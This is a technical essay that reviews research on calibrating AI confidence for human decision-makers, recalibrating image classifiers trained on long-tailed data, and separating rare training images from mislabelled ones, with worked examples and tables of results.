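Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision policy *monotone* if higher confidence, whether the model's or the person's own, never changes a decision from acting to not acting. They call people who decide this way rational, which is a little misleading, because a doctor who had seen the table would sensibly break the rule. They argue that she has no table, and that it would be odd for her to guess that a higher number deserves less trust.

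There are provably infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every monotone policy is worse than the best policy. A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. The result can hold even if the model gives the exact probability of a positive outcome given its inputs, because the person's confidence also depends on information outside those inputs.

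*Human-alignment* is the property that rules such situations out. The model is perfectly aligned with the user if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

where Y = 1 is the positive outcome. In words, if both the user and the model are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the first group must have at least as many positive outcomes in proportion. The table violates this twice. The sure patients at 0.6 benefit less often than the sure patients at 0.4, by 10 percentage points, and less often than the unsure patients at 0.6, by 20 points.

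Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. For imperfect alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez allow violations of up to α, after setting aside a fraction of at most α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. Some monotone policy then comes within

α × [U₁₁ − U₀₁ + 1.5 × (U₀₀ − U₁₀)]

of the best average result, where Uᵢⱼ is again the value of decision i under outcome j. *Human-aligned calibration* means that the model satisfies this condition and is also calibrated to within α. The guarantee can be very loose. In the example α is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 × (45 + 82.5) = 25.5 per patient, while the actual loss was 500 over 400 patients, or 1.25 each.

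Part of the motivation for the theory was the finding that exaggerated confidence can help people. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people use advice, then adjusted the AI's displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. Misalignment may not explain their result, because alignment depends only on the order of the model's numbers, and that order stays the same if the adjustment just pushes every number further from 0.5. The explanation in the previous section, that people otherwise reject too much good advice, is simpler.

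In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider any fixed rule that turns the probabilities of a calibrated person and a calibrated model into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They show that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is in some situations less accurate than the less accurate party alone. The one exception is that the rule can safely defer to a party who is completely certain, since a calibrated party who states 0 or 1 is never wrong. A stated 0.95 is not enough, because it may be far from calibrated once the other party's probability is known. Peng and colleagues conclude that any guarantee requires data on how the person's and the model's predictions behave together.

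### Calibrating separately for each level of the user's confidence

Multicalibration, which uses data of this kind, requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, so that errors in one don't cancel out errors in another. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define the subgroups by the user's confidence.

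In the example, the model would keep its two categories but assign them different numbers depending on what the doctor thinks. For patients she is sure about, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and 0.4 becomes 0.6. For the others, 0.6 becomes 0.7 and 0.4 becomes 0.2. Each number now equals the share of its group who benefit, so a patient with a higher number is always more likely to benefit, whatever the doctor thinks. That is why multicalibration is sufficient for alignment. If the numbers are only accurate to within α/2, two of them can be out of order by at most α, since each can be off by up to α/2.

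A model can be aligned without being calibrated. Its confidence values can all be too high, as long as they are in the right order. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm designed only for alignment would need less data than one that also calibrates the model.

With the new numbers, the doctor can treat every patient above 0.55 and get the full gain of 2,000. She no longer needs to weigh her own opinion, because the number already includes it. But somebody has to tell her that, or she may count her opinion twice, for instance by treating the patients at 0.5 because she feels sure about them.

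To build such a model, developers need a set of cases for which they have the model's output, the true outcome, and the user's confidence before she saw the output. The simpler of two methods that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe takes each level of user confidence separately, sorts its cases by the model's output, and cuts them into bins of equal size. It then replaces the model's output with the share of positive outcomes in the bin. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to

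(K / (α²λγ)) × log(K / (λξ))

where K is the number of levels of user confidence, 1/λ is the number of bins per level, γ is the share of cases at the least common level, and ξ is the accepted chance of failure. Halving α therefore requires four times as much data. With the more general method from the 2017 paper, it requires about 45 times as much.

The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures are only rough. With 100 cases in a bin, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At that bin size, four equally common levels with five bins each would need 2,000 cases. With a rare disease, a doctor might be very sure of the diagnosis in only one patient out of 200, and filling the five bins for that level would then take 100,000 patients.

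### Evidence from four existing tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first tested the theory on data that Vodrahalli and others had collected. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes from census data. People gave their confidence before and after seeing the model's. Whatever their first opinion, they raised their confidence more when the model's confidence was higher, which supports the assumption that people respond monotonically.

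The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one. Advice improved people's scores on all four tasks, but people with advice beat the model alone only on the city task, which also had the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory.

The other tasks fit this pattern less well. On the census task, the largest alignment error was 0.298, by far the worst of the four tasks, yet people with advice scored 79.9% and the model 80.0%. On the painting task, the largest error was only 0.058, but people scored 82.0% and the model 86.7%. The tasks also differed in many ways besides alignment, and the authors urged caution about their conclusions until someone ran an experiment with a fixed task.

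### The card game

For *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play an online game. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's colour and stated how confident they were that it was red. Then they saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise both their guess and their confidence. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

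The AI was calibrated by design. It displayed each probability for two kinds of pile, one with somewhat more red cards than the number implied and one with somewhat fewer, so that they averaged out. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw a sample biased away from the AI's number, with extra red cards when the pile was redder than the AI stated. The rest saw a sample biased towards the AI's number, which hid the information that the AI lacked.

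A fourth group saw cards with the same bias towards the AI's number, but the researchers had first realigned the AI by multicalibration, using data from 302 of the recruits. Each of the four groups had about 100 people, and 340 people overall passed the attention checks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report both kinds of error for each group in the study's preprint.

| Cards that players saw | Largest alignment error | Expected calibration error |
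|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, AI realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the three groups with the original AI, the worst-aligned group had the best calibration, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have picked it.

The researchers measured how often players' final guess matched the majority colour of the pile, which is the best possible guess. Among players whose first guess was wrong by this standard, the match rate was at least 15 percentage points higher in each of the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one. Among players whose first guess was right, the rate was 1 or 2 points lower in the well-aligned groups.

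Fifteen points is a large effect, but the theory doesn't really account for it. The stakes were equal, so the threshold was 0.5. The researchers calculated that the best monotone policy, in which players trust higher numbers more, would have been almost as accurate in the poorly aligned group as in the others.

The choice of cards probably explains much of the gap. Suppose 40% of the cards in a pile are red, but a player sees too many reds and wrongly guesses red. If the sample was biased away from the AI's number, that number must have been below 40%, which clearly favoured black. If the sample was biased towards the AI's number, that number must have been above 40%, and perhaps above 50%, so it gave the player a weaker correction or none. The groups therefore differed both in alignment and in how useful the AI was to players whom the cards had misled.

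Comparing the realigned AI with the original is fairer because both groups saw cards chosen in the same way. Realignment raised the match rate by about 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for an improvement was very strong when the first guess was right (odds of more than 100 to 1) but weak when it was wrong (2.6 to 1).

Even this effect depended on favourable conditions. After exclusions, the researchers had about 6,200 rounds for recalibration, and they used the true share of red cards in each pile, whereas a developer would usually have only one outcome per case. They expect finer bins or more data to produce a bigger effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

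### Users who learn, and users who change

People in the card game also responded monotonically on average, but each person played 24 different rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether individuals were consistent. The assumption may also fail over time, because a user who sees enough outcomes could learn that a particular number misleads her when she feels sure.

Alignment would make that learning easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy has a single cut-off on the model's number for each level of the user's confidence. With 4 confidence levels and 13 possible numbers from the model, a user has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 52 combinations. If the user has K confidence levels and the model can state M values, the total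 loss while learning over T decisions can in general grow at least as fast as √(K × M × T). With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than √(K × T × log T).

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated each combination separately, except on the census task. The learners were computer programs, not people, and they received the outcome after every decision, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

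Recording the user's confidence is also difficult in practice, because she has to state it for every case before she sees the model's number. This takes time, and careless answers make the correction less accurate. In the card game, the researchers also pooled the calibration data from all players. One doctor may be right more often than another when both say they are sure, so a model aligned with the average user could still be misaligned with an individual.

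A model can also change a user's confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, practised with a 94% accurate AI, and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

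All three groups started out far too certain, and only the first became clearly better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured by a component of the Brier score, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, although its accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups. Better calibration helps the users, but it complicates multicalibration. If "sure" means something different after a month with the model, corrections based on the first month's data are out of date, and the developers have to measure the users' confidence again.

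The theory also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think they could extend it to more classes, though they would first have to find reasonable conditions on the values of the different decisions. More classes would also require more data, because a user's confidence can be divided among them in many ways, and each way would need enough cases of its own.

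## Recalibrating image classifiers trained on long-tailed data

Multicalibration needs too much data when one group of cases is small, and image classifiers have the same problem with rare classes. Since about 2021, researchers have trained networks on artificially long-tailed collections of photographs and tried to correct the networks' confidences afterwards. Several methods have cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from around 20% to below 4%. However, part of that error comes from a difference in class prevalence between the training and test images, which users of a real model may not face.

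### How the benchmarks are made

CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, with 500 training images and 100 test images in each of 100 classes. Researchers make the long-tailed version, CIFAR-100-LT, by deleting training images so that the largest class keeps all 500 and each later class has a fixed fraction as many images as the one before it. The size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest is called the imbalance factor. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) lists the usual versions, in which the smallest class has 49 images at a factor of 10, 9 at a factor of 50 and 5 at a factor of 100. That last version keeps about 10,900 of the 50,000 training images, and half of its classes have fewer than 50 each.

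CIFAR-10-LT applies the same idea to ten classes. ImageNet-LT is a subset of the much larger ImageNet. It has 115,800 images from 1,000 classes, with between 5 and 1,280 images per class (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*).

Researchers delete only training images and keep the test sets balanced. A CIFAR-100-LT class with 5 training images therefore still has 100 test images, far more than a real rare class would have. But tail classes also make up a much larger share of the test set than of the training set.

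### When prevalence changes between training and use

Suppose a model has learned to tell a head class from a tail class, with 99 head cases for every tail case. It now receives an image whose features are ten times as common in the tail class as in the head class. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the image belongs to the tail class are the prevalence odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

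(1/99) × 10 = 10/99

Suppose a training set has 99 head-class images for every tail-class image, and a new image's features are 10 times as likely under the tail class as under the head class. The probability of the tail class is then 10/109, or about 9%, so the model predicts the head class with 91% confidence. That confidence is right if the user's cases have the same 99-to-1 ratio. If the two classes are equally common, as in a balanced test set, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the tail class, which should get 10/11, or about 91%. The model is then badly overconfident in the head class.

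The correction for any number of classes follows from the same rule. Let π(k) be the prevalence of class k. A model that has learned the training data perfectly gives class k the probability

p_train(k | x) = p(x | k) × π_train(k) / p_train(x)

If images of each class look the same in use as in training, p(x | k) does not change. Only the prevalences and the overall frequency of x change, so

p_use(k | x) = p_train(k | x) × wₖ / Σⱼ p_train(j | x) × wⱼ, where wₖ = π_use(k) / π_train(k)

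In the example, the head class gets 0.908 × 0.5/0.99 = 0.46 and the tail class gets 0.092 × 0.5/0.01 = 4.59. Dividing each by their sum gives 9% for the head class and 91% for the tail class. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the two-class version for medical models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when an existing classifier's results should change with the new prevalence.

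The assumption that p(x | k) stays fixed defines *label shift*. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes but the probability of each class given an image does not. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives deliberate resampling of classes as an example of label shift.

The correction also requires the new prevalences. If nobody knows them, developers can estimate them from unlabelled cases. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It corrects the model's probabilities using a guess at the prevalences, re-estimates the prevalences from the corrected probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The starting probabilities have to be well calibrated, though, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are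 often overconfident and need calibrating first.

Developers often cause the opposite error by balancing the training data. In the example, a model trained on equal numbers of each class would give the tail class a probability of 91%, but the correct figure is 9% if the user's cases follow the 99-to-1 ratio. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the model's prediction and usually be wrong. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* collects the evidence. Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, and that changing the decision threshold would have improved the balance of errors just as much. Carriero and colleagues (2025) found in simulations of other machine learning models that leaving the imbalance alone always gave equal or better calibration, and that recalibration couldn't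 always repair the damage done by balancing.

### When the model has too few examples

The prevalence correction assumes that the model weights the evidence correctly, which is doubtful for a class with five training images. Suppose the model weights the evidence 10 to 1 in favour of the tail class when the correct ratio is 2 to 1. At the training prevalence, the model gives the tail class a probability of 9% when the correct figure is 2%. Correcting to equal prevalence raises these figures to 91% and 67%, so the error grows from 7 percentage points to 24 even though the correction was done properly.

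*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* explains why such errors affect rare classes more. In one simulation, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 10,000 points, 15% of them from the rarer class, with 4,000 measurements per point. That many measurements let the classifier separate the training points perfectly. On new points, each class's scores followed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. On the training points, the classifier had moved every score that would have fallen short of its class's boundary to that boundary. This affected more than half of the rarer class, so the classifier's perfect accuracy in training was a particularly poor guide to its accuracy on new cases from that class. The class proportions were the same in training and testing, so a change in prevalence can't explain the result. The same pattern appeared in data on cells,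 photographs and film reviews.

Zhong and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT is much more overconfident than one trained on the full CIFAR-100. But the first network had about a fifth as many training images, few of them from the tail classes, and its test set had a different class mix from its training set, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. One way to find out would be to test the network on a long-tailed test set as well.

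### Which classes is the model overconfident about?

*Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2021) and *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (Chen and Su, 2023) both start from the claim that models trained on long-tailed data are overconfident about head classes. *Calibrate* (2022) found that the majority class stayed well calibrated while the minority class became more overconfident as the imbalance grew. These descriptions needn't conflict, because which classes appear overconfident depends on how one groups the errors.

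In a hypothetical test set of 100 head images and 100 tail images, the model labels 95 of the head images correctly but only 40 of the tail images. It labels the other 60 tail images "head". For simplicity, its confidence is always 90% when it predicts the head class and 80% when it predicts the tail class.

| | Images | Right | Share right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted head | 155 | 95 | 61% | 90% |
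| Predicted tail | 45 | 40 | 89% | 80% |
| Truly head | 100 | 95 | 95% | 89.5% |
| Truly tail | 100 | 40 | 40% | 86% |

When images are grouped by predicted class, the model is overconfident about the head class and slightly underconfident about the tail class. When they are grouped by true class, it is underconfident about the head class and overconfident about the tail class. Both results come mostly from the same 60 tail images that the model classifies as head with 90% confidence.

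A person who receives the model's advice sees the predicted class, so she needs to know how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Grouping cases by true class shows developers which classes the model tends to miss, but it is a poor test of calibration. In the 99-to-1 example, 109 cases with the same evidence would include 99 head cases and 10 tail cases. The model predicts "head" for all of them with 91% confidence, which matches its accuracy. If the cases are grouped by true class, the same model looks overconfident on the tail, because it has 91% confidence in 10 predictions that are all wrong.

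The evidence for the claim about head classes is also weaker than it seems. Zhong and colleagues show that, on CIFAR-100-LT, predicted probabilities for classes with more than 100 training images cluster near 1. These predictions are overconfident only if accuracy is lower than the predicted probabilities, and networks usually classify head classes most accurately.

### One temperature for every image

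*Temperature scaling* is the standard method of recalibration, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made it popular in their 2017 paper on overconfident networks. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The earlier raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a temperature of T = 2, they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

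Developers choose the T that minimises the average of −log p(true class) over validation images, which the network was not trained on. This penalty is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Because T is a single number, a small validation set is often enough to estimate it.

Temperature scaling assumes that one adjustment suits every image and that the validation images resemble the cases in use. Both assumptions are doubtful for long-tailed data. In the 99-to-1 example, if the two classes are equally common in use, confidence in the head class should fall from 91% to 9%. No temperature can bring it below 50%, because the head class always keeps the higher score. Temperature scaling can still make confidence match accuracy on average by lowering confidence on other images too.

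Developers usually split off the validation set at random from the training data. Chen and Su set aside a fifth of each long-tailed collection, so most of their validation images came from head classes. The network was less overconfident on those images than on the balanced test set, so the temperature chosen on them was too low for the test set. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 21.8% to 12.2%, which is still large.

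If a user's cases follow the same long-tailed distribution as the training data, this "too low" temperature may be the right one. Raising it to suit a balanced test set would make the model underconfident on those cases.

### A temperature for each class

Islam and colleagues gave each class its own temperature, which rises with the number of training images:

Tₖ = T + γ × (nₖ / n_max)

Here T is the ordinary temperature, nₖ is the number of training images in class k, n_max is the number in the largest class, and γ is a constant set to 0.1 after experiments. The method divides each class's score by that class's temperature, which should lower confidence most for head classes. Because this no longer scales all the scores by the same factor, the predicted class can change.

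| Benchmark (imbalance factor) | ECE before | One temperature | Class temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (10) | 18.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (100) | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Places-LT (996) | 29.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-LT (256) | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Ordinary temperature scaling produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration, and the class temperatures added a little more.

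This is unsurprising because the temperatures differ so little. For CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, T was 2.015, so the temperatures run from 2.016 for the smallest class to 2.115 for the largest. A raw score of 10 becomes 4.96 in the smallest class and 4.73 in the largest, a difference of 0.23. The correction for equal prevalence would subtract the logarithm of each class's size from its score. That would lower the largest class's score by 4.6 relative to the smallest's, about twenty times the 0.23 difference.

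The formula also has the side effect of making a head class more likely when its score is negative, because dividing by a larger temperature moves the score closer to zero. Adding the same constant to all scores can change the result of this method, even though it leaves softmax probabilities unchanged.

Some researchers build the prevalence correction into training. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) tested two such methods, Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment, which add a term based on the logarithm of each class's size to that class's score. Models trained with either method on a sample with an imbalance of 30 to 1 were more accurate on a balanced test set than models trained with general-purpose methods.

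Another option is to recalibrate each class separately without assuming how the error depends on class size. Panchenko and Benmerzoug (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, report that this usually works better than recalibrating all classes together, especially on imbalanced data. But a separate correction needs validation images for every class, and if a fifth of the images are set aside for validation, a class with five images has only one to calibrate on.

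### Borrowing from the head classes

Chen and Su tried to get around this shortage by using head classes to estimate what a tail class would look like with more images. They kept a single temperature but changed how much each validation image counted in choosing that temperature. They worked with the network's features, the numbers it computes for an image just before the final scores.

1. For each class, they fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution p_c to the features, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c.
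2. They measure the distance d between each tail class and every head class, using the Wasserstein distance, which compares both the means and the spreads. A softmax of −d/√D, where D is the number of features, turns the distances into similarity weights sₖ that add up to 1. In CIFAR-100-LT, for example, the tail class "woman" is closest to the head classes "girl" and "boy".
3. They shift each tail class slightly towards the similar head classes. The new mean is μ* = α × μ_c + (1 − α) × Σₖ sₖ × μₖ, with α usually set to 0.998, and they blend the square roots of the covariances in the same way. This gives an estimated distribution q*.
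4. Each validation image x from a tail class gets the weight w(x) = q*(x) / p_c(x), limited to between 0.3 and 5. Images from head classes get a weight of 1.
5. They choose the T that minimises the weighted average penalty.

With α = 1, the method becomes ordinary temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the new method reduced the ECE to 9.8%, compared with 12.2% for ordinary temperature scaling. With a factor of 10, the figures were 1.0% and 2.2%. On ImageNet-LT, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 10.2% to 6.7%, and the new method reduced it to 3.5%. The best of the other methods tested reached 5.5%.

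Chen and Su's justification assumes covariate shift, meaning that p(y | x) is the same in the long-tailed and balanced data. Moreo objects that only the class proportions have changed, so this is label shift. He mistakenly describes the model as trained on balanced data and used on long-tailed data, but his objection holds in either direction. In the 99-to-1 example, the same image has a 9% chance of belonging to the tail class in the long-tailed data and a 91% chance in the balanced data. The assumption does little harm if every image clearly belongs to one class, since the probabilities are then 0 or 1 in both settings. It fails where the classes overlap, and those are the cases where users most need a good confidence figure.

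Under label shift, the weights should be the same for every image in a class and proportional to π_use/π_train. At an imbalance factor of 100, an image from the smallest class should count 100 times as much as one from the largest. Chen and Su's weights instead average exactly 1 within each class before the limits apply, so a tail class has no more total influence than it would without weighting. The weights favour unusual images within tail classes. The network is more often wrong on these images, so favouring them raises the temperature.

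A simpler method gets most of the benefit. In an appendix, Chen and Su compare their weights with plain re-weighting by inverse class frequency, which is close to the weighting that label shift requires. On CIFAR-100-LT, with an imbalance factor of 10 and a ResNet-32 network, ordinary temperature scaling gave an ECE of 2.5%, plain re-weighting 1.9%, and their method 1.5%. With a VGG-19 network, resampling the validation images gave 2.00% and their method 1.99%.

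The results also depend on α. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, α = 0.995 gave an ECE of 7.0% instead of 9.8%, but with a factor of 10, any value below 0.997 made the model underconfident. Chen and Su compared these values on the balanced test set. A developer with such a set could fit the temperature on it directly and wouldn't need the method.

Class-by-class measures improve much less than the ECE. The appendix reports the static calibration error, which averages the calibration gaps of the individual classes. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, it was 5.11% before recalibration, 4.21% after ordinary temperature scaling and 4.08% with Chen and Su's method. On ImageNet-LT, it was 0.051% for the original network and 0.049% with either method. These figures are small because most of the 1,000 probabilities for any image are close to zero. The large fall in the ECE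 on ImageNet-LT is therefore poor evidence that the model's probabilities for individual rare classes became more reliable.

Changes to training had already achieved similar figures. Zhong and colleagues' ordinary network had an accuracy of 45.7% and an ECE of 13.7% on ImageNet-LT. They trained another network with mixup, which blends pairs of images, and then rescaled its final layer using class-balanced data. Accuracy rose to 52.0% and the ECE fell to 2.2%. Using mixup during the rescaling as well raised the ECE to 8.0%, so the result depends heavily on the details of training. Recalibration is mainly useful when developers can't retrain the network.

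### Recent methods and an unexplained disagreement

The methods of 2021 and 2023 are no longer the best on these benchmarks. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, let the temperature depend on how confident the network is about an image compared with other images:

T(x) = a × (1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the share of calibration images on which the network is no more confident than on x, and a and b are positive numbers chosen on the calibration set. Images with relatively low confidence get a higher temperature. All the scores for one image share the same temperature, so the predicted class doesn't change.

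| CIFAR-100-LT | ECE before | One temperature | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 10, Islam and colleagues | 18.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Factor 10, Chen and Su | 20.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Factor 10, Chakraborty and colleagues | 19.1% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Factor 100, Islam and colleagues | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Factor 100, Chakraborty and colleagues | 45.8% | 40.5% | 2.3% |

All the results in the table come from ResNet-18 or ResNet-32 networks. At a factor of 10, the three studies start from similar errors, but ordinary temperature scaling removes most of the error in the two older studies and almost none in the newest. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute its failure to the uneven errors in long-tailed data, but that doesn't explain why it worked in the other studies. A skewed calibration set doesn't explain the discrepancy either, since Chen and Su's was skewed too. Differences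 in network training or in the choice of temperature may be responsible. Until the cause is known, the new method's large lead over temperature scaling is hard to interpret.

Their ImageNet-LT results call for even more caution. For four of the five networks, the ECE before recalibration matches the figure they report for ordinary ImageNet to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if they had trained the networks on different data. Their figure for ResNet-50 is 3.71%, whereas Chen and Su found 10.2% and Zhong and colleagues found 13.7%.

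In a side experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the straight line in the formula with more flexible curves made of two, four or ten segments. On CIFAR-100-LT with a factor of 100, the ECE of a vision transformer (a different type of network) rose from 8.4% with the straight line to 8.8% with ten segments. They think the flexible curves overfitted the parts of the confidence range that had few images.

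Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, base the temperature on the gap between an image's two highest scores. The temperature is usually chosen by minimising the penalty −log p(true class), but in one experiment on ordinary ImageNet, continuing to minimise it reduced the penalty by 15% while the ECE rose by 8% in relative terms. They therefore minimise a smooth version of the calibration error instead, and report good results on long-tailed data and with as few as 50 validation images. But 50 images can't cover 1,000 classes, so the method has to assume that a given gap between scores means the same thing for rare classes as for common ones.

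A model that ignores its input can still be calibrated, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a model is useful. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* therefore gives, for comparison, the Brier score of a model that assigns 10% to each of ten classes, which is 0.9 when summed over the classes. Methods for improving accuracy on long-tailed data don't always help calibration. For example, *PI-H2T* (2025) sometimes raises the ECE slightly.

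These papers measure calibration but do not test human decisions. Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs gives some reason to expect that reducing general overconfidence would help people, but they did not study rare classes. For a user who checks any answer with confidence below 0.8, recalibration helps with a rare class if it moves the model's wrong predictions of that class below 0.8 and leaves the correct ones above. Researchers could count how often this happens using the benchmark predictions they already have.

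## Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

An image classifier can give a photograph's label a low probability for at least two reasons. The photograph may be unlike most others in its class, such as a horse seen from an odd angle, or it may be an ordinary photograph of a horse that somebody labelled "donkey". A developer who knew which was which would collect more photographs like the first and relabel or delete the second. Recalibration doesn't help the developer tell them apart, because it only changes how high the probability is.

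D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to tell atypical images from mislabelled ones by watching how a network learns each image when it is also trained on altered copies of that image. They treat uncertainty about atypical images as epistemic, because more data would reduce it, and uncertainty about mislabelled images as aleatoric, because more data would not. Both tails consist of difficult images within ordinary classes, so the experiment does not cover rare classes.

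Confusing rare images with mislabelled ones causes problems in both directions. Some training methods concentrate on the images with the highest error, and they get worse when even a few of those images are mislabelled. Cleaning methods often delete high-error images, including unusual ones that are useful.

### Planting wrong labels in a clean collection

D'souza and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, so that they knew whether each image was typical, atypical or noisy. In each altered dataset, 60% of the images were typical, 20% atypical and 20% noisy. The noisy images had randomly shuffled labels, so on CIFAR-10 about one in ten of them would have kept the right label by chance.

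They defined "atypical" in two ways. In the frequency variant, the atypical images were a random fifth of the collection. The typical images were another 30%, each included twice, and the researchers left out the remaining 30% to keep the total at 50,000. The atypical images were therefore ordinary photographs that the network saw half as often as the typical ones. The second variant is closer to the usual meaning of the word. It counts as atypical the fifth of images with the lowest consistency scores, which estimate how well networks classify an image they were not trained on. But a wrong label also lowers this score, so the atypical group probably included some images that were mislabelled in the original collection.

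The researchers trained a network for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) under each of three schemes:

- With no augmentation, the network saw the same images in every epoch.
- With standard augmentation, it saw randomly flipped and cropped versions of all the images.
- With targeted augmentation, it saw altered versions of all the images for three epochs. After that, only the 20% with the lowest probability on their assigned label were altered, and the researchers chose these again in every epoch.

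Altered copies of an image serve as extra training data. An oddly photographed horse still shares features with other horses, so training on more versions of it should help the network recognise it. But a horse labelled "donkey" conflicts with all the correctly labelled horses. The network can fit that label only by memorising that image, which is harder if the image keeps changing.

### Better separation, but not always better accuracy

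Without augmentation, the atypical and noisy images had similar probabilities, and the overlap grew during training until the two groups were indistinguishable. With standard augmentation, the atypical images moved up the ranking while the noisy ones stayed at the bottom. Late in training the noisy images began to rise too, which D'souza and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Targeted augmentation kept the groups apart throughout. The researchers judged this from plots of the rankings, so it is hard to say how many good images a developer would lose by deleting everything below a cut-off.

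D'souza and colleagues think targeted augmentation works by giving the network more chances to learn atypical images and making it less likely to memorise noisy ones. The second effect may matter more. Noisy images made up 20% of the collection, the same share that the scheme augmented. Once the network had learned most of the atypical images, the bottom fifth must have consisted mainly of noisy ones.

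Accuracy on the test images followed a different pattern.

| Variant | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | None | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| Frequency | Standard | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Frequency | Targeted | 83.1% | 48.8% |
| Consistency score | None | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Consistency score | Standard | 77.0% | 60.4% |
| Consistency score | Targeted | 85.4% | 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10, targeted augmentation beat standard augmentation by 15 points in the frequency variant and by 8 in the other. On CIFAR-100, it did worse by about 5 and 4 points, respectively. All these networks did worse than those trained on the original datasets, which reached 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

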